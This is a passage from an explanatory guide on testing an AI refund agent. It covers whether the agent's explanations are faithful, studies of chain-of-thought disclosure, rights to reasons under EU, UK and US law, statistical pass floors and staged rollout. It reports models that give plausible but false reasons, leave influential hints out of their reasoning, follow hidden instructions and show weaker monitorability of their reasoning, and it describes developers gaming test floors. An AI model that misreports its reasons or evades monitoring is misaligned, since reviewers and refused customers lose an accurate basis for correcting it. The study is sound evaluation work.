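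For the toaster, the changed case differs only in having a clear photograph. Suppose 20 people predict whether the agent will pay. Before they read the agent's reason, 9 expect it to pay, and afterwards 18 do. The agent refuses again in 25 of 30 runs, so reading the explanation reduced the number of correct predictions from 11 to 2.

A single case proves little about the agent's accounts in general, so the retailer might use 50 decisions. If accuracy rises from 62% to 74% across all of them (also invented), the accounts are worth 12 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

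(0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32.

A score of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they add nothing, and a negative score means they mislead.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the tested models' answers. Each tested model's explanations of its own answers improved these predictions, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones.

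But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was avoiding active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. An average gain can hide cases like this, so the retailer should also count the explanations that turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

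People may gain less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Over 700 predictions, explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, which may be chance, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. GPT-4 is an old model, and results from trivia questions may not apply to refunds. Still, the study is a warning for stage 2, where staff approve the agent's proposals, because reasons that make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate would weaken the review.

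Using a model as the predictor is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that models can make predictions without using the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. If the explanations are for customers, people who resemble customers should do at least part of the test.

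### Changing one factor at a time

The prediction test suggests that the photograph was not the real reason for the decision, but it doesn't identify what was. To find it, testers have to edit the case and run it again. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a factor when changing that factor alone changes the decision, and omits it otherwise.

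Here are invented results for the toaster, with 30 runs of each version because the agent's decisions vary:

| Version | Runs that ended in refusal |
|---|---|
| Original case | 27 |
| Clear photograph (the cited factor) | 25 |
| Neutral note in place of the one about refunds (an uncited factor) | 4 |
| Both changes | 1 |
| Different colour of toaster (a control) | 28 |

The clear photograph made almost no difference, and the change from 27 to 25 could easily be due to chance. Without the note about earlier refunds, the agent nearly always paid, whether the photograph was dark or clear. Its message cited the photograph, which had little influence, and left out the note, which decided the case.

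As in a matched-pair test, each edit should change only one thing, so testers replaced the note with a neutral one of similar length instead of deleting it. They also need to test a version with both the photograph and the note changed. If either a dark photograph or the original note were enough for a refusal, changing only one would not change the decision, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

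This test takes 150 runs, which would cost $3 at two cents each. It needs the original inputs, so it is impossible if the record is poor. It also needs the same model version, which the provider may withdraw, so the retailer should test disputed refusals promptly.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in another model and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, at a total cost of $1 to $2. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

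The same team tested whether examining a model's internal activity could replace such experiments. They gave AI predictors three tools that translate this activity into readable descriptions. None of the tools helped the predictors foresee the effect of an edit better than they could from the transcript alone. The descriptions usually included both the factor and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. When testers can edit a case and run it again, the experiment is better evidence than these descriptions.

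### Why a plausible reason can be false

The agent in the toaster case need not have hidden the note deliberately. Its explanation may not reflect the computation behind its decision, and the same is true of the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". When the agent writes its message, its input contains the case, the policy and the refusal, which is enough to produce a plausible reason. Its training data presumably also contains many refusals that cite evidence or rules, and few that admit to a prejudice against frequent complainers.

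Training can improve the reasons an agent gives without making them a more accurate account of how it decides. In *Why2Speak* (2026), training raised the agreement between a model's stated reasons and the correct ones from 0.378 to as much as 0.474. *Why2Speak* cautions against treating this as an increase in faithfulness. An agent could learn which reason belongs to which kind of case and still decide on other grounds.

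### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers test its faithfulness by planting hints. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

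Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. This rate varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, with no clear link to model size. The models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Such a claim resembles a case note about a previous decision, which a refund agent will often read.

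Such percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Grading the same runs a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. A retailer can compare models within one study, but it should not assume that any of these figures applies to its own agent.

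The text that users see discloses less than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases from the same set of questions and models in which the hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentions the hint but the answer does not. The questions asked only for an answer, so asking directly for the reasons might lead to more disclosure. At the refund desk, a supervisor who reads the agent's reasoning and a customer who reads its message may get different accounts of the same refusal.

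Agents receive much of their information through tools, which makes omissions from their recorded reasoning more likely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The study placed the same cue about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning, in either the user's message or a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, the study checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

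All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. The toaster customer's history also reached the agent as a remark in a tool result. However, Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls themselves, so the models never chose to look anything up, and preferences differ from refund histories. The retailer can adapt the method by moving the same fact between the customer's message and the order record.

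Telling models to be open about their sources does not reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant fact to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

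### Does the written reasoning take part in the decision?

There would be little point in reading a model's reasoning if the model only made it up after deciding. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test for this in agents, which replaces one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one, lets the agent continue from there, and checks whether the final answer changes.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) uses a related method to study how agents come to follow hidden instructions. The researchers kept the first part of an agent's reasoning and regenerated the rest many times. On banking tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variation in the outcome, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. So the decision took shape while the agent reasoned, and what it had already written affected what it did next. The study used situations in which the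 agent had followed the hidden instructions in some runs but not in others, because there the reasoning could most affect the outcome.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that, before a model has written any reasoning, its internal activity strongly predicts whether it will call a tool. This is compatible with the earlier result, despite seeming to contradict it, because a strong initial leaning can still change. Neither result implies that the written reasoning is complete. Reasoning about the photograph could contribute to a refusal even if the main cause was the note, which the reasoning never mentions.

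Newer models may be harder to check in this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor its reasoning. OpenAI says that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the model's reasoning. One such method is to edit the case and compare the outcomes, which works even if the agent writes no reasoning.

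### Reliable outcomes or reasons?

Some people would say this effort is misplaced, because a customer needs the right decision more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked. A retailer that has measured a 1% error rate in refund decisions knows more about its next 10,000 refunds than it could learn from an explanation of each one. Explanations can also do harm by making reviewers overconfident. Human staff aren't always right about their own motives either.

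The opposing view is that an error rate doesn't help an individual customer who has been refused. To contest the refusal, she must know which fact to dispute. A true reason lets her correct a mistake or send better evidence. The false reason in the toaster case would lead her to send a new photograph, and in 25 cases out of 30 she would be refused again.

Relying on outcomes alone also makes wrong refusals harder to find than wrong payments, because a refusal leaves no payment in the ledger. Once the agent is in use, the retailer will learn of wrong refusals mainly from customers who object, and customers are less likely to object if they weren't given a usable reason. The recorded error rate in production may therefore be low partly because the decisions are hard to contest.

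The retailer needs the record in every case to measure reliability. For a small payment that the customer wanted, the record is enough. Refusals, and changes to account details at stage 4, also need a reason, however reliable the agent is, because the person harmed by an error is often the only one who can spot it.

It can also reduce its dependence on the agent's account. Young describes an earlier method, by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer, so the written steps produce the result. At the refund desk, the agent could establish the delivery date, the item and whether the photograph shows damage. A program would then apply the policy and generate the reason from the rule that decided the case. The note about earlier refunds could not affect that last step, because the program has no input for it. It could still influence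 how the agent interprets the photograph, so the agent should not have the notes when it examines the photograph. The method suits a written policy with clear conditions but will work poorly for complaints the policy doesn't cover.

### Legal rights to reasons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where Article 22 permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

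In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand, and a complex formula is not enough. The dispute began when an automated credit check led a mobile operator to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. A small sum therefore does not by itself make a decision trivial, although a refused $45 refund may still fall below the threshold.

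Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers significant adverse decisions in most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, even if a person made the final decision. Because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for those uses to 2 December 2027, anyone wanting to rely on Article 86 before then should take legal advice.

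The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 with new rules on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, organisations must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

In the United States, the right to be given reasons for a decision depends on the type of decision. For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under its Regulation B, lenders must state the specific principal reasons, and citing internal standards alone is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". An agent that refused a loan because of a note but cited the applicant's income would fail that standard, even if its letter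 was convincing.

California's rules on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that already use it for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. People will be able to ask how the system's logic worked and how the business used its output in their case. The rules do not cover refunds, so the invented retailer, which serves only American customers, probably has no duty under these laws to explain why it refused the toaster claim.

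The retailer could still follow the European court's suggestion that a company might tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the toaster, it would naturally write "we would have paid if the photograph had been clearer". The repeated runs show that this is false, so the retailer should pay the $45 and correct the agent before sending that sentence to anyone else.

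## Deciding whether the results are good enough

The retailer has now measured its refund agent's accuracy, stability, security, bias and explanations, and has to decide whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $50 on its own. It can compare the results with floors, which are minimum results set before testing. The agent must reach every floor, however good its other results are.

### What an average conceals

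Suppose the retailer scored each of the five properties out of 100 and averaged the scores, and two agents scored the same on four of them. On the fifth, 99% of the first agent's runs were free of severe rule violations, such as giving a customer somebody else's address, compared with 99.99% of the second agent's. Over 10,000 requests a month, the first agent would commit 100 severe violations and the second would commit one. Yet their averages would differ by only 0.2 points, and the first agent could make up the difference by being one point more accurate.

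Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in their safety measures as a hard constraint. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues say an organisation cannot issue a Profile if the agent fails even one safety floor, however well it performs on average. For example, a bank agent that sorts alerts about financial crime must never attempt to close a case, file a report with a regulator or contact a customer, and its drafts must contain no invented facts.

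A requirement of zero violations needs a stated number of tests, because an agent is more likely to meet it when it is tested fewer times. An agent with no violations in 50 runs could still break the rule in almost 6% of its work. Hsu and colleagues want every test plan to state the number of runs, but they list how many are needed as an open research question.

The retailer should write down its minimum acceptable scores, with a date and a name, before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the agent will find reasons to consider its score high enough.

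### Setting a floor from a tolerable loss

A floor for accuracy can start from the loss the retailer is willing to bear:

maximum error rate = tolerable monthly loss / (requests per month × average cost of an error)

In this invented example, mistakes by the retailer's staff cost $8,000 a month, and the person accountable for the refund desk will not accept a higher cost from the agent's mistakes. If an error costs $10 on average, the maximum error rate is 8,000 / (10,000 × 10), or 8%, so the agent must be at least 92% accurate.

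The average cost of an error is the least reliable number in this calculation. In the earlier comparison of two agents with 95% accuracy, the average error cost $9.60 with one and $32 with the other. At $32 an error, the same $8,000 would cover errors in only 2.5% of cases. Expensive errors therefore need a separate limit. If a severe violation costs $200 to put right and the retailer will accept $2,000 a month in such costs, it can tolerate ten violations a month, or 0.1% of requests.

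The $8,000 is a choice, and critics call floors arbitrary, but the people who would bear the loss can debate a sum of money more easily than a percentage. They can also check whether a different sum would change the decision. A tolerable loss of $10,000 would give a floor of 90%, and $6,000 would give 94%. If the agent would get the same verdict at all three floors, the exact figure doesn't matter.

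The retailer can't set every minimum standard by calculating financial gains and losses. Refusing more valid claims from one group of customers than from another is unacceptable regardless of the money involved, so the minimum standard for that depends on the law and the retailer's judgement.

### How far a test score can be trusted

The agent gets 188 of 200 tasks right, or 94%, which looks better than the floor of 92%. But another 200 tasks would probably give a different score. The Wilson interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with the result. For a measured rate p̂ in n independent tests, its ends are

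(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 89.8% to 96.5%. The true rate could plausibly be below 92%, so the test hasn't shown that the agent meets the floor. It also wouldn't show that the agent meets a floor of 90% or 94%, so the choice between $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 makes no difference to this decision.

The result is less impressive than it looks because an agent with a true success rate of 92% would get 188 or more tasks right in about 18% of such tests. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same type of interval for 2,160 runs of each task. With that many independent tests, an interval around 94% would extend about one percentage point in each direction.

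A score of 94% would clear the 92% floor if it came from about 710 tasks. But an agent whose true rate is 94% has only about an even chance of scoring that high. To give such an agent an 80% chance of passing, the retailer needs about 1,340 tasks, because the agent's true rate is only two points above the floor.

### Repeated runs and new cases

The formula assumes independent tests, so it would not give a valid interval if the retailer ran its 200 tasks five times each and reported 1,000 results. A task that the agent gets wrong once is likely to go wrong again. If 940 of the runs succeeded, the retailer would get an invalid interval of 92.4% to 95.3%, which would make the agent seem to meet the floor.

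*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates two sources of variation in test results: some tasks are harder than others, and the agent behaves inconsistently on the same task. The share that comes from differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation, ρ. For T tasks with K runs each, the equivalent number of independent tests is

T × K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 294 independent tests (1,000 / 3.4). The interval then becomes 90.7% to 96.2%, and the agent no longer meets the minimum. Even unlimited repeats of those 200 tasks would be equivalent to only 333 independent tests, whereas 1,000 different tasks would be equivalent to 1,000.

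Testers can estimate ρ from outcome consistency C, after the correction for the number of runs, and accuracy a:

ρ = 1 − (1 − C) / (4a(1 − a)).

An agent with 94% accuracy and a consistency of 0.91 has a ρ of 0.6. This value is realistic, since GPT-5.5's results on Princeton's airline tasks give about 0.67. If an agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, ρ is 1 and the repeats add no evidence about its accuracy. Testers still need repeats to measure stability, and repeats also help them compare versions of an agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* calculates how many runs each configuration needs before its average score is reliable enough for such comparisons.

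### When no test finds a violation

If severe violations occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero violations in n tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the retailer needs about 3,000 tests without a violation. If one violation occurs, it needs about 4,750 tests in total, and if two occur, about 6,300. The retailer should include these numbers in its test plan, because adding runs until the result looks good reduces the confidence below 95%.

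For the worst failures, the amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 820 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day. Some people conclude that testing for severe failures is pointless.

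Engineers in such fields also analyse how a failure could happen. Nuclear regulators, for example, model thousands of possible failure modes. The retailer can similarly test the cases where it expects trouble. Suppose the agent pays without evidence only when a photograph won't open, which happens in 2% of requests. If it handles 300 such cases without a violation, the violation rate is at most about 1% of those cases, or 0.02% of all requests. A random sample would need 15,000 requests to establish the same limit. The smaller test is enough only if violations don't happen elsewhere, which the 3,000 ordinary runs can only partly check.

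The retailer can also test the agent and its safeguards separately. If the agent attempts a severe violation in at most 0.1% of runs, and a second check misses at most 1% of such attempts, then at most one request in 100,000 ends in harm, or about one every ten months. Supporting those two limits takes 3,000 runs of the agent and 300 planted violations, compared with 300,000 runs for a direct test. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the second check doesn't tend to miss the same cases that mislead the agent. If the second check is another language model, it may well miss them.

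A payment credential that works only for the original card avoids this problem. If the retailer can neither measure nor block a severe failure, it should not give the agent the access that makes the failure possible.

### A scorecard for paying alone

In the first round of tests, two prohibited actions went through, names affected approvals, and the agent gave the wrong reason for a refusal. The retailer has fixed these faults and retested the agent on new cases. All figures in the scorecard are invented, and the upper limits for zero counts are at 95% confidence.

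| Property | Floor | Result | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 92% of tasks correct | 188 of 200 | 89.8% to 96.5% | Not shown |
| Stability | Two runs agree on at least 90% of tasks | 191 of 200 | 91.7% to 97.6% | Met |
| Severe violations | At most 0.1% of runs | 0 of 3,000 | 0% to 0.1% | Met |
| Handover | At least 95% of out-of-scope cases go to staff | 295 of 300 | 96.2% to 99.3% | Met |
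| Controls | Every scripted request outside the limits refused | 60 of 60 | None, since the script gives the same result each time | Met |
| Attacks | Success in at most 10% of scenarios, with 100 attempts at each | 0 of 40 | 0% to 7.2% | Met |
| Bias | Approval gap between paired names of at most 2 points | 0.3 points in 1,000 pairs | −1.0 to 1.6 points | Met |
| Reasons | At least 80% of refusals cite a factor that changes the decision | 92 of 100 | 85.0% to 95.9% | Met |

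An agent meets a floor only if the whole range is on the right side of it. This rule stops an agent from meeting the bias floor merely because the test was small. The range for attacks is less certain than the others because it assumes that future attacks will resemble the 40 scenarios.

The agent has met seven of the eight floors, and its accuracy score is above the eighth. One reason for the retailer to wait anyway is that an agent that handed every case to staff would also meet those seven, since it would pay nobody and refuse nobody. Only the accuracy floor requires the agent to handle cases itself, because needless handovers count as errors.

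"Not shown" means that the retailer lacks the evidence to give the agent more authority, not that the agent has failed. The agent therefore stays at stage 2, and a person continues to approve each refund. This rule can also hold back a good agent. If it had a 5% chance of missing each of eight floors by bad luck, it would miss at least one about a third of the time. Tests therefore need to be large enough that a good agent is likely to pass.

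The retailer could repeat the accuracy test with 1,340 tasks, but it should first read the 12 errors. The 200 tasks were a random sample of last month's requests:

| Type of request | Tasks | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 140 | 3 |
| Wrong item sent | 40 | 1 |
| Parcel never arrived | 20 | 8 |

Requests about missing parcels are again the main source of errors. The harness can send them to staff, based on the category that customers choose on the returns form.

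Without the missing-parcel tasks, the agent got 176 of 180 right, with an interval of 94.4% to 99.1%. The retailer can't approve stage 3 on that basis, because it chose which tasks to remove after seeing the errors. It needs a new test of 200 requests that the harness has let through, including any about missing parcels that customers put in the wrong category.

The agent passes if it gets at least 192 right, the smallest number that puts the whole interval above 92%. An agent with a true rate of exactly 92% would pass about 2% of the time. If the refund agent is right about 97.6% of the time on these requests, as the earlier breakdown suggested, it has roughly a 95% chance of passing. The test can be far smaller with the narrower scope because the agent is well above the 92% floor on these requests.

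### Repeated attempts and other ways to game a floor

Once an agent must meet a floor to be released, people have a reason to reach it by any available means, and the simplest is to keep retesting. Suppose an inadequate agent has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and its developers change a few words in its instructions after each failure and test again. By the same formula used for repeated attacks, ten independent tries give about a 40% chance of at least one pass. Even under the stricter rule of 192 out of 200, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 92% would have about a 17% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

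The retailer should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, use new cases each time and report every attempt, including failures. If it allows ten attempts and wants to keep the overall chance of wrongly passing the agent below 5%, the chance of a wrong pass on each attempt can be no more than 0.5%.

People can also choose a claim that is easier to meet. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that organisations and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. They propose basing the classification on evidence and treating any claim without it as unprofiled, though they say pilots still have to show whether this is enough. To protect the tests, they recommend keeping the correct answers secret, replacing scenarios regularly, checking whether anyone can manipulate the scoring, and investigating unusual successes. Testers usually investigate failures, so a sudden jump from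 90% to 99% may get less attention than it should.

These measures make gaming harder but can't prevent it. It helps to set floors so that gaming one makes another harder to meet. For example, an agent that hands everything over will have trouble meeting the accuracy floor. It also helps if the person who signs the scorecard gains nothing from the release.

### Who vouches for the result

The retailer wrote, ran and graded its own tests, so others may want to know how much to trust its scorecard. The Agent Reliability Profile has three levels of assurance for this purpose:

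| Level | What happens | Who vouches for it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The organisation compiles its documents and settings; nobody runs the agent | The organisation | A statement of what it believes it has deployed |
| 2, validated | The organisation tests the agent in its own environment | The organisation | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in that environment | The assessor | The same finding, from somebody outside the organisation |

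None of the levels can be used to compare an agent with another organisation's. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark for that, in which an independent assessor runs agents in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. The benchmark makes results comparable but gives no extra assurance about how an agent will behave in production.

An organisation may have better evidence for some parts of its claim than for others. Hsu and colleagues give separate levels to the autonomy tier, operating domain, action classes and controls, and use the lowest as the overall level. Suppose an outside firm verifies the refund agent's action limits and controls, and the retailer itself tests the operating domain. If nobody has tested whether staff take over when the agent asks for help, the tier is only asserted, and the whole Profile is at level 1. This is reasonable because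 at stage 3 the agent has no fallback other than staff taking over.

An independent assessor reduces the risk that somebody has chosen easy tests or ignored bad results, but can't make a small test more informative. An outsider who finds 188 successes in 200 tasks gets the same interval as the retailer. Level 3 is also less clearly defined than the other levels, because the draft doesn't yet define who qualifies as an assessor or what counts as a conflict of interest.

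For refunds of up to $50, level 2 is probably enough, because the retailer bears most of the loss. The case for an outside assessor is stronger at stage 4, when customers could lose their accounts because of a mistake.

### Releasing changes on automated results alone

Some organisations let automated tests make the final decision on a release, with no person reviewing the results. In surveys by the news site VentureBeat, the share of respondents from organisations using autonomous agents who said their organisation allowed this or planned to fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

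VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, which covers the June survey, describes the question as whether organisations would let an autonomous agent put a code or system change live "on automated evaluation results alone, with no human-in-the-loop validation". The 75% and 56% include both organisations that already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes and those building systems to allow it within a year. In August, only 32% already allowed it and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

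The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). The August survey had 140, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. The Wilson interval for August is roughly 47% to 65%. The July interval is 66% to 82% at its narrowest, assuming all 108 respondents used such agents. These ranges do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

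However, both samples were self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and confidence intervals don't correct for that. August's sample included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, and the survey doesn't show why. June's figure of 66% appears to cover all 157 respondents, including those without autonomous agents, so it isn't comparable with the later two figures.

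Respondents had reason to be cautious. In August, 61% of those whose organisations test before release said that, at least once in the past year, an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This figure is not the tests' error rate, because an organisation that releases many features is likely to see at least one such failure even if its tests are rarely wrong. Nobody can calculate the error rate from the survey, which doesn't report how many features each organisation released.

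A minimum standard also needs enforcement. In a survey by the software company Harness, 74% of organisations were confident that their tests would catch a failure that affected production, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release. The retailer can build such a gate by withholding the agent's payment credential until all eight rows of the scorecard are marked "Met" and the person accountable for the refund desk has signed it.

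## Extending responsibilities in stages

Suppose the refund agent passes its second accuracy test, and all eight rows of the scorecard now read "Met". The retailer could conclude that the agent is good at refunds and let it pay any refund up to $500 from the next day. Or it could start with refunds of up to $50 and raise the cap later, which would delay the savings. The delay is worthwhile only if the agent could do much more damage with a wider scope, or if the retailer can learn something from limited live use that it can't learn from tests.

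### How losses grow with scope

The expected loss depends on how many requests the agent handles, how often it errs, what an error costs and how much of that cost the retailer can recover:

monthly loss = requests × error rate × cost per error × (1 − share recovered)

In this invented example, 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests are for $50 or less. The agent gets 2% of them wrong at an average cost of $30, and the retailer recovers nothing, so it loses 6,000 × 0.02 × $30 = $3,600 a month. Errors on the other 4,000 requests, which are for larger sums, cost $200 on average. At the same error rate, they would add 4,000 × 0.02 × $200 = $16,000 a month. Letting the agent handle these requests too would increase its workload by two-thirds and the retailer's monthly loss more than fivefold, to $19,600.

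The error rate may also rise above 2%. Expensive orders often contain several items, which makes part-refunds harder to calculate, and larger refunds attract more fraud. At a 5% error rate, the larger requests would add $40,000. Errors may also become harder to reverse. Staff can cancel a payment that the retailer holds for a day, but they may never be able to undo the harm once a thief has used a customer's account.

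Limited live use also exposes the agent to situations that nobody thought to test. If it pays 500 refunds on its own in its first week, each capped at $50, the retailer can lose at most $25,000 in payments, and would lose $300 at the expected error rate. An unforeseen problem that affects 1% of requests has a 99% chance of occurring at least once among those 500, but one that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance. A short live trial is therefore likely to expose common problems but miss rare ones, and someone still has to check the payments to notice either kind.

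IMDA recommends gradual rollout for this reason, and suggests initially limiting who can use the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Its main example is GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services. In October 2025 GovTech gave two coding agents to its own employees only, for use on less critical systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During this phase it built central logging and a controlled way to make those connections, and hired or assigned testers to attack the safeguards. It also found faulty network settings and too many requests for approval, and addressed both before it began extending the agents to developers in other government bodies, with contractors to follow. IMDA's account has no error rates, so it can't be used to measure how much harm this approach prevents.

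### What each stage adds

The retailer's four stages need one more in front of them, in which the agent decides live cases but changes nothing.

| Stage | New evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The agent's decisions on live cases, beside independent decisions by staff | How customers, fraudsters and payment systems respond to the agent |
| Drafting | What staff change, and how customers react to the edited messages | What would happen if nobody corrected the drafts |
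| Approval of each action | Whether the agent's proposals work in the live systems | How the agent performs without a reviewer |
| Acting alone below limits | Errors that nobody intercepts; changes in customers' behaviour | How the agent handles larger sums and excluded cases |
| Wider scope | Results on the added work | Rare failures, until enough cases have passed |

In **shadow running**, the harness passes each live request to the agent, lets it read the real records, and intercepts any call that would change a record or reach a customer. Staff handle the same request as usual, without seeing what the agent decided. Suppose the agent and staff agree on 1,840 of 2,000 requests, or 92% (all figures invented). This rate doesn't measure the agent's accuracy, because staff make mistakes too. A reviewer who doesn't know who made each decision judges the 160 disagreements and sides with staff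 in 90 and with the agent in 70. The reviewer also checks 200 of the agreements and finds that both were wrong in four, which suggests about 37 shared errors among the 1,840. The agent therefore made about 127 errors and staff about 107, for accuracies of roughly 93.7% and 94.7%. This gives the retailer a human standard for comparison, which few test sets provide.

But a shadow run stops being realistic as soon as the agent does something that staff did not. If it asks for a receipt, no customer answers. If it requests a payment, the harness has to return an invented confirmation, so the agent never has to deal with a card that the bank rejects. If it would have paid a dishonest customer, nobody learns whether that customer would have come back the next week with a larger claim. More shadow running cannot fill this gap, because the agent's decisions don't affect anybody.

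**Drafting.** Once staff can see the agent's draft, their decisions are no longer independent of it. The retailer can measure this influence by hiding the draft in a random 5% of cases. If staff refuse 12% of requests when the draft is hidden and 8% when they can see it, the drafts are changing their decisions. A reviewer has to read a sample of cases to find out whether the decisions got better or worse.

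**Approval of each action.** The agent's approved actions now move real money, so the retailer can see whether payments arrive and what customers do next. But it may mistake the reviewers' accuracy for the agent's. If 6% of the agent's proposals are wrong and reviewers stop two-thirds of those, errors remain in only 2% of cases. If the retailer removed the reviewers because of that low rate, its errors would triple. It therefore has to measure the agent's error rate on the original proposals, before anyone edits or rejects them.

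**Acting alone below limits.** This stage is the first to show what the agent does when nobody corrects it, and it is slow because customers need time to adapt. Its length should depend on the number of cases rather than a fixed period. An agent that handles 6,000 small refunds a month completes 3,000 in about two weeks. A situation that occurs in one request in 1,000 comes up only six times a month, so collecting 300 examples would take more than four years. Written scenarios have to cover such rare situations, however long the stage lasts.

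### Testing the people who approve

At stage 2 the reviewers are the main safeguard, so the retailer should test them too. Reviewers can start approving proposals out of habit, and this gets more likely as the agent improves. A reviewer who handles 119 requests a day sees two or three wrong proposals a day if 2% are wrong, but only about one every four days if the rate falls to 0.2%. At the lower rate, careful checking almost never finds anything. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as placing too much trust in a system because it has worked well so far.

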